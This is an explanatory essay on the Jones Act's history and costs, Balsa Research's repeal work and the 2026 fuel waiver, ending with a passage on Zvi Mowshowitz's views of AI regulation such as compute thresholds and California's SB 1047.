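# The Jones Act, Balsa Research and the argument that bad AI regulation is hard to undo

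## What the Jones Act does and what Balsa Research does about it

The Jones Act requires ships carrying cargo between American ports to be built in the United States, owned and crewed by Americans, and registered under the American flag. It is section 27 of the Merchant Marine Act of 1920, which Senator Wesley Jones of Washington State steered through Congress. Many countries reserve cabotage, or transport between two places in the same country, for their own carriers. The American rule is unusually strict, and people have been asking Congress to repeal it for about as long as it has existed.

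Zvi Mowshowitz founded Balsa Research, a very small nonprofit that is one of the groups working to repeal the Jones Act. He writes mainly about AI and supports some regulation of the most powerful models. The Act is also a useful test case for the worry that lawmakers could pass a badly designed AI law and then find it very hard to remove. How useful it is depends partly on what the Act does and what it costs, both of which are more disputed than its critics tend to acknowledge.

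### The law and its origin

The Jones Act's cargo rule, now the U.S. Code's *Transportation of merchandise* section, covers any part of a cargo's journey between two American points "by water, or by land and water", even by way of a foreign port. The ship must belong to American citizens, though if a company owns it, Americans need to hold only 75% of the stock. The ship must also have a certificate called a coastwise endorsement, which, with some exceptions, only a ship built in an American yard can get. The Coast Guard accepts a ship as American-built even if its engines, propellers, bow and stern came from abroad. Anyone who breaks the rule can lose the cargo or pay at least its full value.

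Jones added the words "by land and water" because of the Alaska trade. Congress had reserved coastal cargo for American-owned ships since 1817, but shippers had been finding ways round the rule for decades, according to *Shipping Under the Jones Act*, a 2019 background report by the Congressional Research Service. In 1891 one shipper sent 250 kegs of nails from New York to Los Angeles via Antwerp, apparently because two foreign ships cost less than one American ship, and a court found nothing illegal in it. After Congress closed that route, merchants supplying Alaska began sending goods by rail to Vancouver and onward in foreign ships. Jones, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, stopped them by extending the ban to journeys that combined land and water and by changing "ports" to "points".

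In *Repeal the Jones Act of 1920*, Mowshowitz gives this as the immediate motive. He also cites a wish to protect the country's investment in the ships it had built for the First World War, and says the law was sold to the public on grounds of wartime readiness.

The Alaska part is well supported. Winston & Strawn's *Is the Jones Act Really 106 Years Old?* (2026), by the maritime lawyer Charlie Papavizas, calls section 27 an "afterthought" that closed a loophole left by a 1912 Attorney General's opinion. The Alaska Policy Forum (2021), a critic of the Act, names two Seattle steamship companies that were losing business to the Canadian route. Congress made an exception for some Canadian rail routes but expressly excluded Alaska from it. Alaskans were furious, and *When Did The Jones Act Become The "Jones Act"?* (2024), also by Papavizas, recounts that the territory sued. The Supreme Court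 dismissed the case in 1922 because the constitutional clause at issue protected states, and Alaska was not yet one.

The 1920 statute as a whole dealt mainly with the war-surplus ships, setting out how to sell them and keep them busy in foreign trade. Papavizas writes that growing the domestic fleet was no part of the Act, which seems a little too strong. In *The Merchant Marine Act of 1920*, an article defending the new law, Jones complained that foreign ships carried most of the trade with America's island possessions, which in some cases was worth over $100 million a year. Another section of the statute was meant to bring that trade under the coastal rules.

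The act's stated purpose, in section 1, is to meet the country's need for a merchant marine that can carry most of its commerce and serve as a naval auxiliary in war. Jones had the recent example of the First World War. Foreign ships had been cheaper before 1914, so America had hardly any of its own, and freight rates soared when the war came. The House passed the final bill by only 145 votes to 120, with 168 members not voting, according to Sea History (2019).

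If section 27 mostly restated a rule from 1817, then comparing the periods before and after 1920 does not cleanly show the law's effects, and critics who write as though it does are claiming more than the history supports.

### Ships, yards and routes

Balsa Research's *Keeping Up Against the Joneses* (2025) counts only 93 oceangoing vessels eligible under the Act. Mowshowitz breaks them down into 56 tankers, 23 container ships, eight fairly small general-cargo ships and six ships that carry wheeled cargo. None of them can carry liquefied natural gas in bulk, so the United States, the world's largest exporter of it, cannot ship it from Texas to Boston.

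The shipyards are in no better state. According to estimates collected by the Congressional Research Service, an American-built ship cost about 20% more than a foreign one in 1922, 50% more in the 1930s, twice as much in the 1950s and three times as much by the 1990s. A tanker now costs roughly four times the world price, and a container ship perhaps five times. Running an American-flag ship cost 2.7 times as much as running a foreign one in 2010, mainly because of crew wages. The number of yards able to build large ships has fallen from 21 to five over about three decades. Balsa usually counts four, because the fifth is on Lake Michigan and a full-sized ocean carrier could not reach the sea from there.

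At those prices, shippers use the fleet mainly where they have no choice. According to figures Mowshowitz takes from a study of coastal shipping, 35% of the tonnage travels on routes to Hawaii, Puerto Rico and Alaska. Another 25% is short-range fuel transfer where the pipelines are already full, 25% is iron ore crossing the Great Lakes to steel mills, and 10% goes to west coast cities without another connection. Customers on such routes pay higher prices. In 2018, sending a twenty-foot container from Jacksonville, Florida, cost $2,937 to Puerto Rico on an American-flag ship and $1,765 to the neighboring Dominican Republic.

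Defenders say the Act is meant to support the military, not to make shipping cheap. It keeps some shipyards open and some sailors employed in case the military needs them, and the head of the federal Maritime Administration told Congress in 2018 that most American mariners owe their jobs to it. But at the same hearing, the general in charge of military sealift testified that a reassessment was needed because the fleet was shrinking.

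### How much does it cost?

The most careful recent estimate, *Impacts of the Jones Act on U.S. Petroleum Markets* (Kellogg and Sweeney, 2025), covers only the petroleum industry. Gulf Coast refineries export fuel as far as Asia, yet the East Coast imports the same fuels from across the Atlantic. The paper estimates what would have happened in 2018 and 2019 if foreign tankers had been free to carry fuel between the two coasts.

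They had to estimate what foreign tankers would charge to carry fuel from the Gulf to the East Coast, because the Jones Act bars those voyages. They took freight rates for foreign tankers leaving the Gulf for Canada, Mexico, Panama and Rotterdam, and fitted a formula in which the rate on a given date is αₜ(β₀ + β₁d), where d is the distance and αₜ lets all rates rise and fall with the tanker market. For refined fuels, each extra thousand nautical miles adds about 75 cents a barrel. The estimated rate from Houston is $1.23 a barrel to Port Canaveral in Florida and $1.84 to New York, while the price gap between the coasts averaged $2.19 for gasoline and $2.84 for jet fuel. Shipping these fuels on foreign tankers would therefore have been profitable if the law had allowed it.

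The model then redirects Gulf exports up the coast month by month, starting with the Southeast because it is nearest, then the Central Atlantic states, then New England. It stops when the freight cost exceeds the price gap or the exports run out. East Coast prices fall only where Gulf fuel replaces all imports, because otherwise the last imported barrel still sets the price. This is why gasoline drops by 76 cents a barrel in the Southeast but only 11 cents in New England.

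Without the Jones Act, average East Coast prices would have been lower by 63 cents a barrel for gasoline, 80 cents for jet fuel and 82 cents for diesel. Gulf Coast gasoline would have cost 30 cents a barrel more. A barrel holds 42 gallons, so the East Coast saving on gasoline is about a cent and a half per gallon. The per-barrel unit is easy to miss. A commenter on Mowshowitz's essay quoted a passage, no longer in the text, that expressed amazement at the 63 cents in a way that could make readers think of the price at the pump.

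In total, consumers would have gained $769 million a year and producers would have lost $367 million, for a net gain of $403 million after rounding. The producers are companies that sell oil and fuel, mainly to the East Coast. Kellogg and Sweeney leave out what shipowners and shipyards would lose, because they had no way to separate those firms' profits from their real costs. They still think their figures are too low for the long run, because the model holds consumption and production fixed and omits natural gas, Puerto Rico, the West Coast and the cleaner-burning gasoline that much of the East Coast uses.

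Mowshowitz gives a very different estimate, that repeal might permanently raise American GDP by 3%, and acknowledges that it is an intuitive, back-of-the-envelope calculation. About 1% of American goods by value now travel by water. Mowshowitz guesses that the share was 10 to 20% a century ago, puts Europe's share of domestic freight today at 40%, makes some allowance for Americans having moved inland, and concludes that ships would carry five to ten times as much without the Act and similar laws. An industry-funded study credits the Act with about $150 billion of economic output a year. Five to ten times that is $750 billion to $1.5 trillion, while 3% of a $23.3 trillion GDP is about $700 billion, just below that range.

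This calculation deserves little weight. The same essay calls the $150 billion figure absurd as a measure of the Act's benefits, because it counts all the commerce of every vessel that has to comply, including river barges. Output also differs from GDP, and moving freight from trucks to ships would reduce trucking's contribution. Balsa Research's *Current Thinking Around the Jones Act* puts the European share at 28%, not 40%. The calculation also assumes that Congress would loosen every related restriction until American law was about as permissive as Europe's, which goes well beyond repealing section 27.

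Three percent of GDP is around $700 billion a year, some 1,700 times the net gain in Kellogg and Sweeney. Some of that difference is legitimate, because they studied a few fuels on the Gulf and East Coasts over two years, while Mowshowitz is thinking of the whole economy with decades to adapt, including cargo that stopped moving by ship long ago and so doesn't appear in today's freight bills. But the economy-wide studies that Kellogg and Sweeney cite run from roughly $0.7 billion to $19 billion a year. Even the most generous scenario Mowshowitz quotes, $135 billion from an OECD model, is under 0.6% of GDP. The Act is very probably a net cost to the country, but nobody has shown a cost on the scale of 3% of GDP.

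### Were the yards doomed anyway?

Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, doubts that the Act ruined American shipbuilding. In Mowshowitz's summary, Potter argues that the yards have been uncompetitive since the Civil War, when the rest of the world gave up wooden ships, and that the huge building programmes of the two world wars depended on spending whatever it took. The Congressional Research Service agrees about the early period, saying that cheap timber gave America an advantage, which it lost to Scotland and England with the arrival of iron steamships.

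Mowshowitz calls this a strong case and admits that foreign competition might not have saved the yards. But he argues that this would not have mattered much, because Americans would have bought many more ships from abroad and the yards would have survived on repair work. Having ships is worth more to a country than building them, unless it expects a long war that cuts it off from its allies' yards. Congress could address that risk by subsidising yards directly.

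This argument for repeal works, but it undercuts the essay's claim elsewhere that the Act destroyed the yards outright. If Potter is right, the yards were in trouble regardless, and the Act's harm is the cost to everyone who would have used cheaper ships. The price gap has widened since 1922, which fits the idea that protection let the yards fall further behind. But coastal shipping had the same protection before 1920, so there is no unprotected period for comparison.

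### Balsa Research

Balsa began work in June 2023. It was mostly one person, Jennifer Chen, with Mowshowitz as an unpaid adviser and fundraiser, until May 2026, when it hired a full-time maritime analyst in Washington. According to Chen's latest fundraising letter, published in *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Balsa receives around $100,000 in a typical year and received $280,000 in 2025. It spent about $143,000 in 2025, including $87,000 on wages and $45,000 on research grants. It is now asking donors for $650,000.

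Balsa Research says it "does not engage in lobbying" because it thinks a century of direct advocacy has achieved little and one more voice would not add much. This is true only under a fairly narrow definition of lobbying. Balsa talks to congressional staff and has testified before a federal agency, but American tax law counts attempts to influence legislation as lobbying, and not comments on an agency's proposals. Balsa complains that other critics, including the libertarian Cato Institute, keep making the case against the Act without working backwards from what a successful repeal would need.

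Balsa is starting by gathering better data on the Act's effects. In March 2024 it invited academics to propose studies of the Act's cost because, according to Chen (2024), in *Balsa Research 2024 Update*, nobody had attempted one for several decades. That overlooks at least the OECD's 2019 study. Balsa has funded two economic studies, invited proposals for others on jobs, and used tracking data to work out what each of the 93 ships does. It plans to put the results into a "policy binder" for officials and their staff, with short summaries, a longer technical review and answers to common objections. It would then work with lawyers on model legislation.

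The bill would include compensation. Balsa argues that repeal would produce enough gains to leave shipyards, carriers and mariners no worse off, which might soften the unions' opposition. Mowshowitz suggests buying out the fleet, valued at between $4.6 billion and $30 billion, at a 50% premium and, if necessary, giving the yards another $15 billion a year in Navy contracts or subsidies. These sums would be small next to a 3% rise in GDP, but they would use up most of a gain of $19 billion a year and far exceed one of $0.7 billion. A cheaper deal that covered only the owners' and workers' actual losses could still pay for itself, but the studies have to come first, because nobody can design such a deal without knowing what those losses are.

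Balsa then waits for the political conditions for reform, with the research and the draft ready, and does not try to create those conditions itself. They may be closer than usual, given that a broad waiver for petroleum cargoes began in March 2026 and the White House extended it by 90 days in November, as Murray (2026) reports in *White House Extends Jones Act Waiver*. Still, Balsa Research's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the effort "probably fails".

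### The export proposal of 2025

The one pending policy decision Balsa has dealt with so far concerned exports. In February 2025 the Office of the US Trade Representative, which handles trade policy for the president, proposed heavy port fees on Chinese-built ships. A less noticed part of the package would have required American-built, American-flagged ships to carry 20% of the country's seaborne exports. Balsa Research's *Springtime in DC* (2025), Chen's account of the episode, explains why this alarmed her. Existing ships of this kind could carry about 2% of those exports, and American yards took 52 months on average to deliver a new one. Once the ships were full, the rule would limit how much the country could export.

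Chen expected to find that a larger organization had already made the point, but the car makers' trade group had asked only for a delay of at least seven years. A 60-page analysis from the National Retail Federation noted that the rule would restrict exports, but its model assumed that the missing ships existed. So Balsa filed a comment, and on March 26 Chen testified before officials from eleven departments and agencies. Most of the nearly sixty speakers at the two-day hearing focused on the port fees.

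About a month later the Trade Representative dropped almost all of the export rule. What remained applied only to liquefied natural gas, starting at 1% of exports in 2029, and America had no suitable tankers for that either. Chen claims "something like 1-3% of the credit". The fundraising letter at the end of that year more loosely attributes the result "at least in part" to Balsa's research and outreach. Chen's smaller claim is easier to believe, but it is still a guess. According to the passage Balsa Research quotes from the agency's summary, most of the comments that objected to the timetable also mentioned the shortage of American ships, so Balsa was less alone in raising the problem than it had thought. In November 2025 a trade deal with China suspended the whole package for a year. By then Chen had returned to working on the Jones Act, after what she describes as minor disagreements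 with Mowshowitz over whether another submission would make any difference.

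## Why the Jones Act has never been repealed, and what the 2026 waiver shows

People who call the Jones Act unrepealable can mean different things. Taken literally, the word is wrong, since Congress can repeal the Act with an ordinary law. It can also mean that repeal is so unlikely in any given year that reformers should spend their time on something else. Or it can mean that repeal would require offering the people who would lose by it enough to satisfy them, and that nobody has yet done so.

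John Arnold, a philanthropist who funds policy research, comes closest to saying that repeal isn't worth attempting. According to Mowshowitz, Arnold favors repeal but "wants to give up on this one and fight other battles". Mowshowitz is paraphrasing a podcast interview, and Arnold's quoted words are milder. In them, he says that unions are very much against repeal, and that people feel the country needs a shipbuilding industry for its defense and has to support one somehow.

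Mowshowitz thinks the government could buy the unions' consent. Dockworkers would gain from more coastal trade, and the government could pay sailors two million dollars each if nobody offered them a better union job. By the essay's figures, about 3,000 mariners crew Jones Act ships, so paying all of them would be a one-time cost of about $6 billion. If the unions refused every offer, reformers could wait until Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress, then pass repeal without the unions' support. A reader commented under the essay that the main opposition would come from trucking and railroads. That is a fair point, and it is stronger the more cargo Mowshowitz expects ships to take from them.

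Balsa Research expects "market forces and external pressures" to end the Act eventually, but admits that its own effort will probably fail. Both can be true, because repeal can be likely in the long run and still unlikely while any particular charity is working on it.

Seeking repeal may be worthwhile even if it is unlikely to succeed. In a passage from the fundraising letter that Mowshowitz published in December, Dylan Matthews of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving calculates that its usual standard would justify spending $1.7 million for a 1% chance of bringing repeal forward by ten years. Under that standard, a grant must produce benefits worth a thousand times its size. If the unit of benefit is roughly a dollar, his figure implies that the Act costs about $17 billion a year, near the top of the range of published estimates. If the whole annual cost were Kellogg and Sweeney's $403 million,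 the same reasoning would justify spending about $40,000.

### Why the losers stay quiet

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups so often beat large ones in politics. Someone who lobbies for a change does the work but shares the benefit with everybody, so people with little at stake leave the lobbying to others. Kellogg and Sweeney's $769 million a year for consumers comes to a little over two dollars per American. Few people would write to Congress over that amount, but a shipyard whose whole order book depends on the law has a strong reason to.

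*Is the Jones Act invincible?* (Zoellick, 2025) includes a transcript of an account by Colin Grabow, who studies the Act at the Cato Institute and campaigns against it. A former congressman told Grabow that soon after the election, men from a maritime union came to the office with a campaign check and an endorsement, and asked only that things stay as they were. The congressman never heard from the Act's opponents. Ed Case of Hawaii, one of the few members of Congress who wants reform, has routinely faced challengers with money from groups that support the Act.

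Hawaii doesn't fit the theory well, though. Mowshowitz cites an estimate that the Act costs a Hawaiian family about $1,800 a year, which is hardly a diffuse cost, yet both of the state's senators support the law, as do both of Alaska's. Grabow attributes this to lobbying by the carriers, shipyards and unions. Fear of losing a regular service probably also plays a part, since the industry stresses the current ships' reliability in its Puerto Rico campaigns.

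Gordon Tullock, another economist, described a further obstacle in 1975 and called it the transitional gains trap. When a government first protects a trade, the people already in it receive a windfall. Later entrants have to pay to join, by buying a license or some other asset, so they may earn only an ordinary return. If the government ends the protection, they lose what they paid, although they never received the windfall.

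Jones Act ships are assets of this kind. Matson, a carrier serving Hawaii, is buying container ships from a Philadelphia yard for about $334 million each, and Grabow estimates that one would cost about $60 million in Asia. If Congress opened the trade to foreign-built ships the day after delivery, a competitor could match Matson's new ship for less than a fifth of the price. Much of the extra $274 million has gone into expensive construction, so there may be no excess profit to compensate anyone with. Each new ship also gives its owner a reason to defend the law for as long as the ship lasts.

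Tullock's own example was the taxi license. New York never repealed its license system, but ride-hailing apps destroyed most of the licenses' value, which is roughly the outcome Balsa hopes for. In freight, mainland companies that found coastal ships too expensive switched to trucks, trains and pipelines long ago, which left them little reason to fight the law. Outside competition can therefore help a bad law survive by drawing away the customers who would have complained.

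Congress's procedures also favor the Jones Act's defenders. A repeal bill normally has to get through committees in both chambers, get 60 votes in the Senate and be signed by the president, and opponents need to block only one of these steps. Related laws also help the defenders. The Foreign Dredge Act of 1906 keeps foreign-built dredgers out of American harbors, and an 1886 law restricts foreign passenger ships. Mowshowitz considers the dredging law an even clearer case for repeal, but he decided to target the Jones Act first because its supporters defend the dredging law to protect the Jones Act.

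Supporters also argue that tax, labor and immigration laws would still apply to foreign ships after repeal and would reduce the savings. In a law article on the industry lobby's website, Beason, Conner and colleagues make this a central objection to past estimates of the Act's cost. The objection is reasonable when an estimate ignores these laws, but none of the laws requires anyone to buy a ship from an American yard.

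### The attempts so far

The last organized push for repeal with broad backing came in the mid-1990s, according to Balsa's letter. Companies that ship goods formed a Jones Act Reform Coalition, and carriers, shipyards and unions formed a task force to oppose it. The coalition faded, but the task force became the American Maritime Partnership, which is still the main lobby for the law.

Senator John McCain of Arizona later introduced bills to repeal the Act in 2010 and 2017. In January 2015 he also proposed ending the American-build requirement through an amendment to a bill on the Keystone XL oil pipeline, citing a cost estimate by the US International Trade Commission. None of these proposals became law.

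After the government waived the Act following hurricanes Harvey and Maria in 2017, the Act's supporters got Congress to make waivers harder to obtain in 2021. Until then, a 1950 law had allowed waivers that were "in the interest of national defense" (Winston & Strawn, 2026). Mowshowitz writes that no waiver is now possible until the federal Maritime Administration has surveyed the market for American ships and found none, but this proved too strong because the military kept a separate route. That route requires an "immediate adverse effect on military operations", and in 2026 the government used it to issue a far broader waiver than the hurricane ones.

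### The defenders' case

Defenders offer a simpler explanation, that the law has lasted because it does something the country wants. A war in the Pacific would require ships to carry supplies, sailors to crew them and yards to repair them, and private companies won't keep all this ready in peacetime at their own expense. Congress could pay for it directly, but it could cut an annual subsidy in any year. Reserving the coastal trade costs the Treasury very little and gives shipowners some reason to expect that a ship will have work for decades.

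Defenders also want to keep foreign powers from carrying fuel and other goods between American cities. The Lexington Institute (2026), a think tank, argues that China would move into the coastal trade if the Act were repealed. On this view, today's tiny fleet is a poor argument for repeal, because there might be no fleet without the Act.

Critics reply that the country is paying for a reserve it doesn't have. By Mowshowitz's figures, the number of qualified American merchant mariners fell from 25,000 in 1990 to under 12,000 in 2017, and the military's own sealift fleet is largely foreign-built. Mowshowitz prefers the model of the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which airlines promise aircraft and crews for emergencies in return for peacetime military business, and the aircraft don't have to be American-built. Congress could also keep the ownership rule and drop the American-build rule, which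 accounts for most of the extra cost.

Critics often cite Roosevelt's waiver of the Act when the United States entered the Second World War, but it is weak evidence against the security argument, because a rule meant to build up a fleet in peacetime can sensibly be suspended in wartime. The fall in the number of mariners is stronger evidence. It doesn't show that repeal would produce more of them, but a country that really wanted the reserve would have tried another way of paying for it by now. The security argument helps explain why Congress wants some maritime policy, but it is a weaker explanation for why Congress has kept the Jones Act.

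### The waiver of March 2026

The war with Iran tested both accounts. Iran's attacks on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz pushed up fuel prices, and on March 17, 2026 the Department of Homeland Security waived the Act at the request of the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. The waiver let foreign ships carry crude oil, gasoline, jet fuel, fertilizer and several other cargoes between any American ports.

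Jonathan Whitworth, who helps run a Jones Act shipping company, told Argus that this was the first blanket waiver for all kinds of energy products that didn't require the Maritime Administration to call anyone to look for an American ship. News reports often describe it as the longest waiver in the law's history. Dlouhy (2026), in *Trump To Extend Shipping Waiver For Oil, Fertilizer For 90 Days*, more cautiously calls it the longest and broadest in over seven decades, wording that allows for the possibility that the wartime waivers of the 1940s were longer or broader.

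The waiver was meant to last 60 days. The government extended it once, to August 16, and by early summer members of both parties were objecting. In a June letter, the office of Rep. Carbajal, a California Democrat, called the waiver "unprecedented and unjustified" and said there was little evidence that it had made gasoline cheaper (Office of Rep. Carbajal, 2026). More than 50 House Republicans then asked President Trump to let it expire (Patteson, *Top House Republicans call for Jones Act waiver to expire*, 2026). Speaker Mike Johnson was among them (Reuters, *House Republican Leaders Urge Trump to Let Jones Act Waivers Expire*, 2026). Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress, the situation in which Mowshowitz had hoped to outvote the unions, but the party's House leaders wanted the Act enforced again.

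Trump still extended the waiver in August, but added limits after shipbuilders and their allies in Congress complained that it was hurting the domestic industry. Before each voyage, a company now has to file a "Vessel Availability Request" giving the ship, the cargo, the route and a national defense justification (Holland & Knight, 2026). The Maritime Administration surveys the market for an American ship, and the Department of War decides on the request.

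Murray reports that waiver voyages then fell by 73%. In *White House to Extend Jones Act Shipping Waiver* (2026), MarineLink reports about 300 waivers under the blanket terms and about 48 from August to mid-November. That is nearly the same drop, from two a day to roughly one every two days. The official numbers are a little rough, since Grabow found signs of 15 tanker voyages missing from them in *The Jones Act Waiver Has Moved More Energy Than Official Numbers Show* (2026). The new review is the obvious cause of the drop, though demand for the ships may have changed too.

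In November the American Maritime Partnership again urged Trump to let the waiver lapse. Republicans had just lost the midterm elections badly, with voters angry about the cost of living, and Trump extended the waiver for another 90 days, to February 14, 2027. The case-by-case review stayed in place. *Jones Act Waiver Extended Another 90 Days* (Schuler, 2026) quotes Aaron Smith, who heads a trade group for offshore vessel operators. Smith complained that investors learn from each renewal that an official could take away American ships' business "on the whim of a bureaucrat", and warned that their money would go abroad.

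### Did foreign tankers take American ships' work?

Foreign tankers moved a lot of fuel. Shipments from the Gulf Coast to the West Coast in April and May were more than four times their level a year earlier, according to *Waterborne shipments from the U.S. Gulf Coast increased in April and May* (2026), an analysis by the EIA, the federal energy statistics agency. Puerto Rico received bulk propane from the mainland for the first time, according to the Cato Institute's tracker of the voyages. Drivers would have noticed little, since analysts expected the waiver to lower gasoline prices by pennies per gallon at most, which is about what Kellogg and Sweeney's estimates imply.

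Balsa was well placed to check whether the protected fleet suffered, because it had studied the same ships before the war. For *Where Jones Act Vessels Go* (2025), Balsa took the 93 eligible vessels from a government list and looked up each one's 15 most recent port calls in a ship-tracking database. A loaded ship sits deeper in the water, so Balsa inferred which way the cargo was going from each ship's depth at each port. Over about two months, 54 tankers and 31 cargo ships were working, and eight vessels were idle or nearly so.

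The only cargo ship running a regular service between mainland ports was a small one that carries rocket parts. One tanker, built in France in 1994, had begun taking liquefied natural gas from Texas to Puerto Rico under an exception for older foreign-built ships, so Mowshowitz's claim in his essay that no eligible ship can carry the gas in bulk is out of date.

Balsa repeated the exercise during the waiver and finished in September 2026. According to its letter, all Jones Act vessels "continued to be fully utilized" while dozens of foreign tankers entered the trade. "All" presumably excludes ships like those already idle in 2025, one of which was waiting to be scrapped. Balsa concludes that there was substantial unmet demand for moving fuel by sea, and Cato's tracker supports this conclusion.

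The consultancy Navigistics reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Its study, which gCaptain summarizes, found American ships available for about 87% of the qualifying waiver voyages. The two findings may be less contradictory than they look, because even a busy fleet has some ships between jobs. But if the fleet was fully employed, an American tanker that took a waiver cargo would usually have had to leave another cargo behind.

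Navigistics also found that Chinese interests controlled 18.5% of the waiver vessels. The Cato Institute's *Defenders of the Jones Act Have Lost* counters that allies and neutral registries supplied the ships, but a ship's flag is often a poor guide to who owns it.

Even if Balsa is right about 2026, the result doesn't carry over easily to repeal. The law firm Reed Smith pointed out in March that many Jones Act tankers were on long-term charters, so their customers had to keep paying for them whatever foreign ships charged. The Hormuz crisis had also made foreign tankers scarce. Argus reports that international rates for fuel tankers were above comparable Jones Act rates when the waiver began, a rare situation that left foreign ships little room to undercut Jones Act ships. In a normal year foreign ships would be much cheaper, so a Jones Act shipowner who lost no business during the waiver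 still has good reason to fear permanent competition.

### Suspended but still in force

The president has let foreign ships into much of the coastal fuel trade for nearly nine months without asking Congress to amend the Act. Similarly, in 1985 the Customs Service began allowing foreign cruise ships to carry passengers on round trips from American ports, as long as they stopped abroad, without any change to the passenger law. Officials can therefore change how much a law restricts even if Congress doesn't repeal it for a century.

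Exceptions like these can take pressure off Congress, because oil companies get foreign tankers when they need them most and have less reason to spend money on a fight for repeal. But they could also make repeal more likely. Balsa reports that some major petroleum companies have become more vocal about what the Act costs them since the waiver began. And if Smith is right that extensions frighten investors, fewer owners will buy $334 million ships, and in time fewer people will have fortunes that depend on keeping the law. A PwC study for the pro-Act Transportation Institute estimated that a long waiver could cut American shipbuilding activity by $2.6 billion, The Maritime Executive reports. That figure needs some caution, since the institute also commissioned the $150 billion estimate of the Act's benefits, but a decline is plausible.

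The episode fits best with the view that repeal is unlikely in any given year. The House leadership wanted the restriction back despite a war, high fuel prices and hundreds of useful foreign voyages. Mowshowitz's idea that compensation would change this remains untested, because nobody offered the yards or the unions anything. The default also favors the Act's defenders. Unless the administration acts again, the waiver covers only cargo loaded before midnight on February 14, and after that the 1920 rule applies in full without a vote in Congress.

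## What Mowshowitz argues about AI regulation

Mowshowitz wants Congress to repeal the Jones Act, replace the main federal law on environmental review and make it easier to build housing. He also wants the government to monitor the training of the largest AI models and eventually regulate it. He discussed all of this in a February 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*. He objects to the shipping and building rules because he thinks they do great harm for little benefit, so he can consistently support a rule that he thinks would do great good for little harm.

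Mowshowitz thinks AI is different because future systems might kill everyone. Courts can deal with most dangerous products after they cause harm, since a company that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to take care. But an AI developer could build a model capable of more damage than the company could ever pay for. Some mistakes would also be permanent. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can keep a copy, so there is no way to switch them all off.

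He also stresses that few companies would have to comply with the laws he supports. These laws apply to frontier models, meaning those at or near the limit of current capability, and only a handful of developers can afford to train one. The number of companies matters less than he suggests. Few companies own Jones Act ships either, but their customers bear much of the law's cost. If an AI law delayed a useful model by a year, everyone who would have used it would lose something. So the argument holds only if compliance would take little time and money, and much of his writing on particular bills is about whether it would.

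### The executive order

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. One clause required any developer training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government and describe its safety precautions. Owners of very large data centers had to report too. Mowshowitz thought this clause mattered far more than anything else in the order.

A compute threshold like this one creates a legal duty when training a model uses more than a set amount of computation. Compute is a crude measure of danger, but Mowshowitz considered it the only usable one. The threshold was just above the estimates for every model at the time, so the duty would begin with the next generation. Some campaigners had wanted a threshold of 10²³, a thousand times lower. Mowshowitz called that a very big mistake because their proposals would effectively have forced OpenAI to delete GPT-4, then the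 leading model.

The order didn't stop anyone from training a model. Mowshowitz said Meta would still have complied if it had written that it was training a giant model and would give it to everyone to see what happened. When critics called the order a ban on mathematics, he replied that anyone who could pay for 10²⁶ operations "could afford to write a memo".

A rule this easy to comply with doesn't achieve much by itself. Mowshowitz valued it for the principle that the government has a right to know about such training, and perhaps to step in. He would have preferred "much more active interventions", but those needed Congress. People who worry that small AI rules grow into large ones can fairly point out that he hoped this one would.

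### SB 1047

In February 2024 state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic misuse and accidents. In May 2024 Mowshowitz defended the bill in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* but found two serious flaws in the draft.

Under an early draft of the bill, a company could take another developer's weak model and train it until it was far more capable, and the original developer would still be responsible for it. Mowshowitz proposed shifting responsibility to the company doing the extra training once that training reached 25% of the original compute, or 10²⁶ operations if that was lower. The final bill did something similar, with a cut-off of 3×10²⁵ operations and $10 million.

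The draft's other flaw was that it measured danger by comparing a person using the new model with a person who had no access to any model covered by the law. As powerful models became common, almost every complicated task would be easier with one, so even a harmless new model could look dangerous. Mowshowitz wanted the comparison to include models that developers had already shown to be safe. The final bill exempted harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere, but other covered models still didn't count as "elsewhere", so legislators seem to have fixed the flaw only in part.

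By August 2024 the bill had been amended many times, in several cases at the request of the AI company Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* went through the amended bill clause by clause. The bill applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train. Their developers had to publish and follow a safety plan, test whether the models could cause mass casualties or $500 million of damage, and be able to shut down every copy they controlled. They also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

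The bill held developers to "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases. Mowshowitz liked this standard because courts weigh the cost of a precaution against its benefit. He contrasted it with nuclear power, where the standard is as much safety as a plant can reasonably achieve and, by his account, nobody weighs the costs. But under American radiation rules, operators are supposed to take economics into account. If nuclear regulation became as costly as he believes despite this, the word "reasonable" does less to limit costs than he suggests.

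Mowshowitz thought the audits were the only requirement that might impose a real cost for little return. He expected them to cost less than 1% of what a developer spent on computing, and a small prediction market gave an 81% chance that one would be available for under $500,000. He also welcomed the removal of an unrelated clause that would have made sellers of computing power publish uniform prices.

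Mowshowitz worried that other changes made the bill too weak. The attorney general could fine a developer 10% of its training cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, but only after harm had occurred or when there was an imminent threat to the public. Before that, the state could ask a court to order the developer to stop, but such orders are hard to get. Mowshowitz found this "rather scary" for a law about catastrophes, but still thought SB 1047 was worth passing. Another California bill, AB 3211, dealt with labeling AI-generated content and called for watermarks with 99% reliability. He thought it would do far more harm than SB 1047 and complained that hardly anyone had noticed it.

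Mowshowitz accepted that some people had good reasons to oppose SB 1047, including anyone who saw no catastrophic risk, and principled libertarians who expected regulation to backfire and didn't think AI was dangerous enough to be an exception. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

### The permit bill

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, went much further in a model bill it announced on April 9, 2024. The bill would create a federal agency to sort AI systems into tiers and require permits for the more dangerous ones. A developer would need separate permits for its hardware, for training, for holding the weights and for releasing the model, and would have to apply again after any substantial change. In his post *RTFB* (a rude abbreviation for "read the bill"), Mowshowitz called the proposal serious and thoughtful and agreed with most of its core ideas, including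 permits for sufficiently dangerous models.

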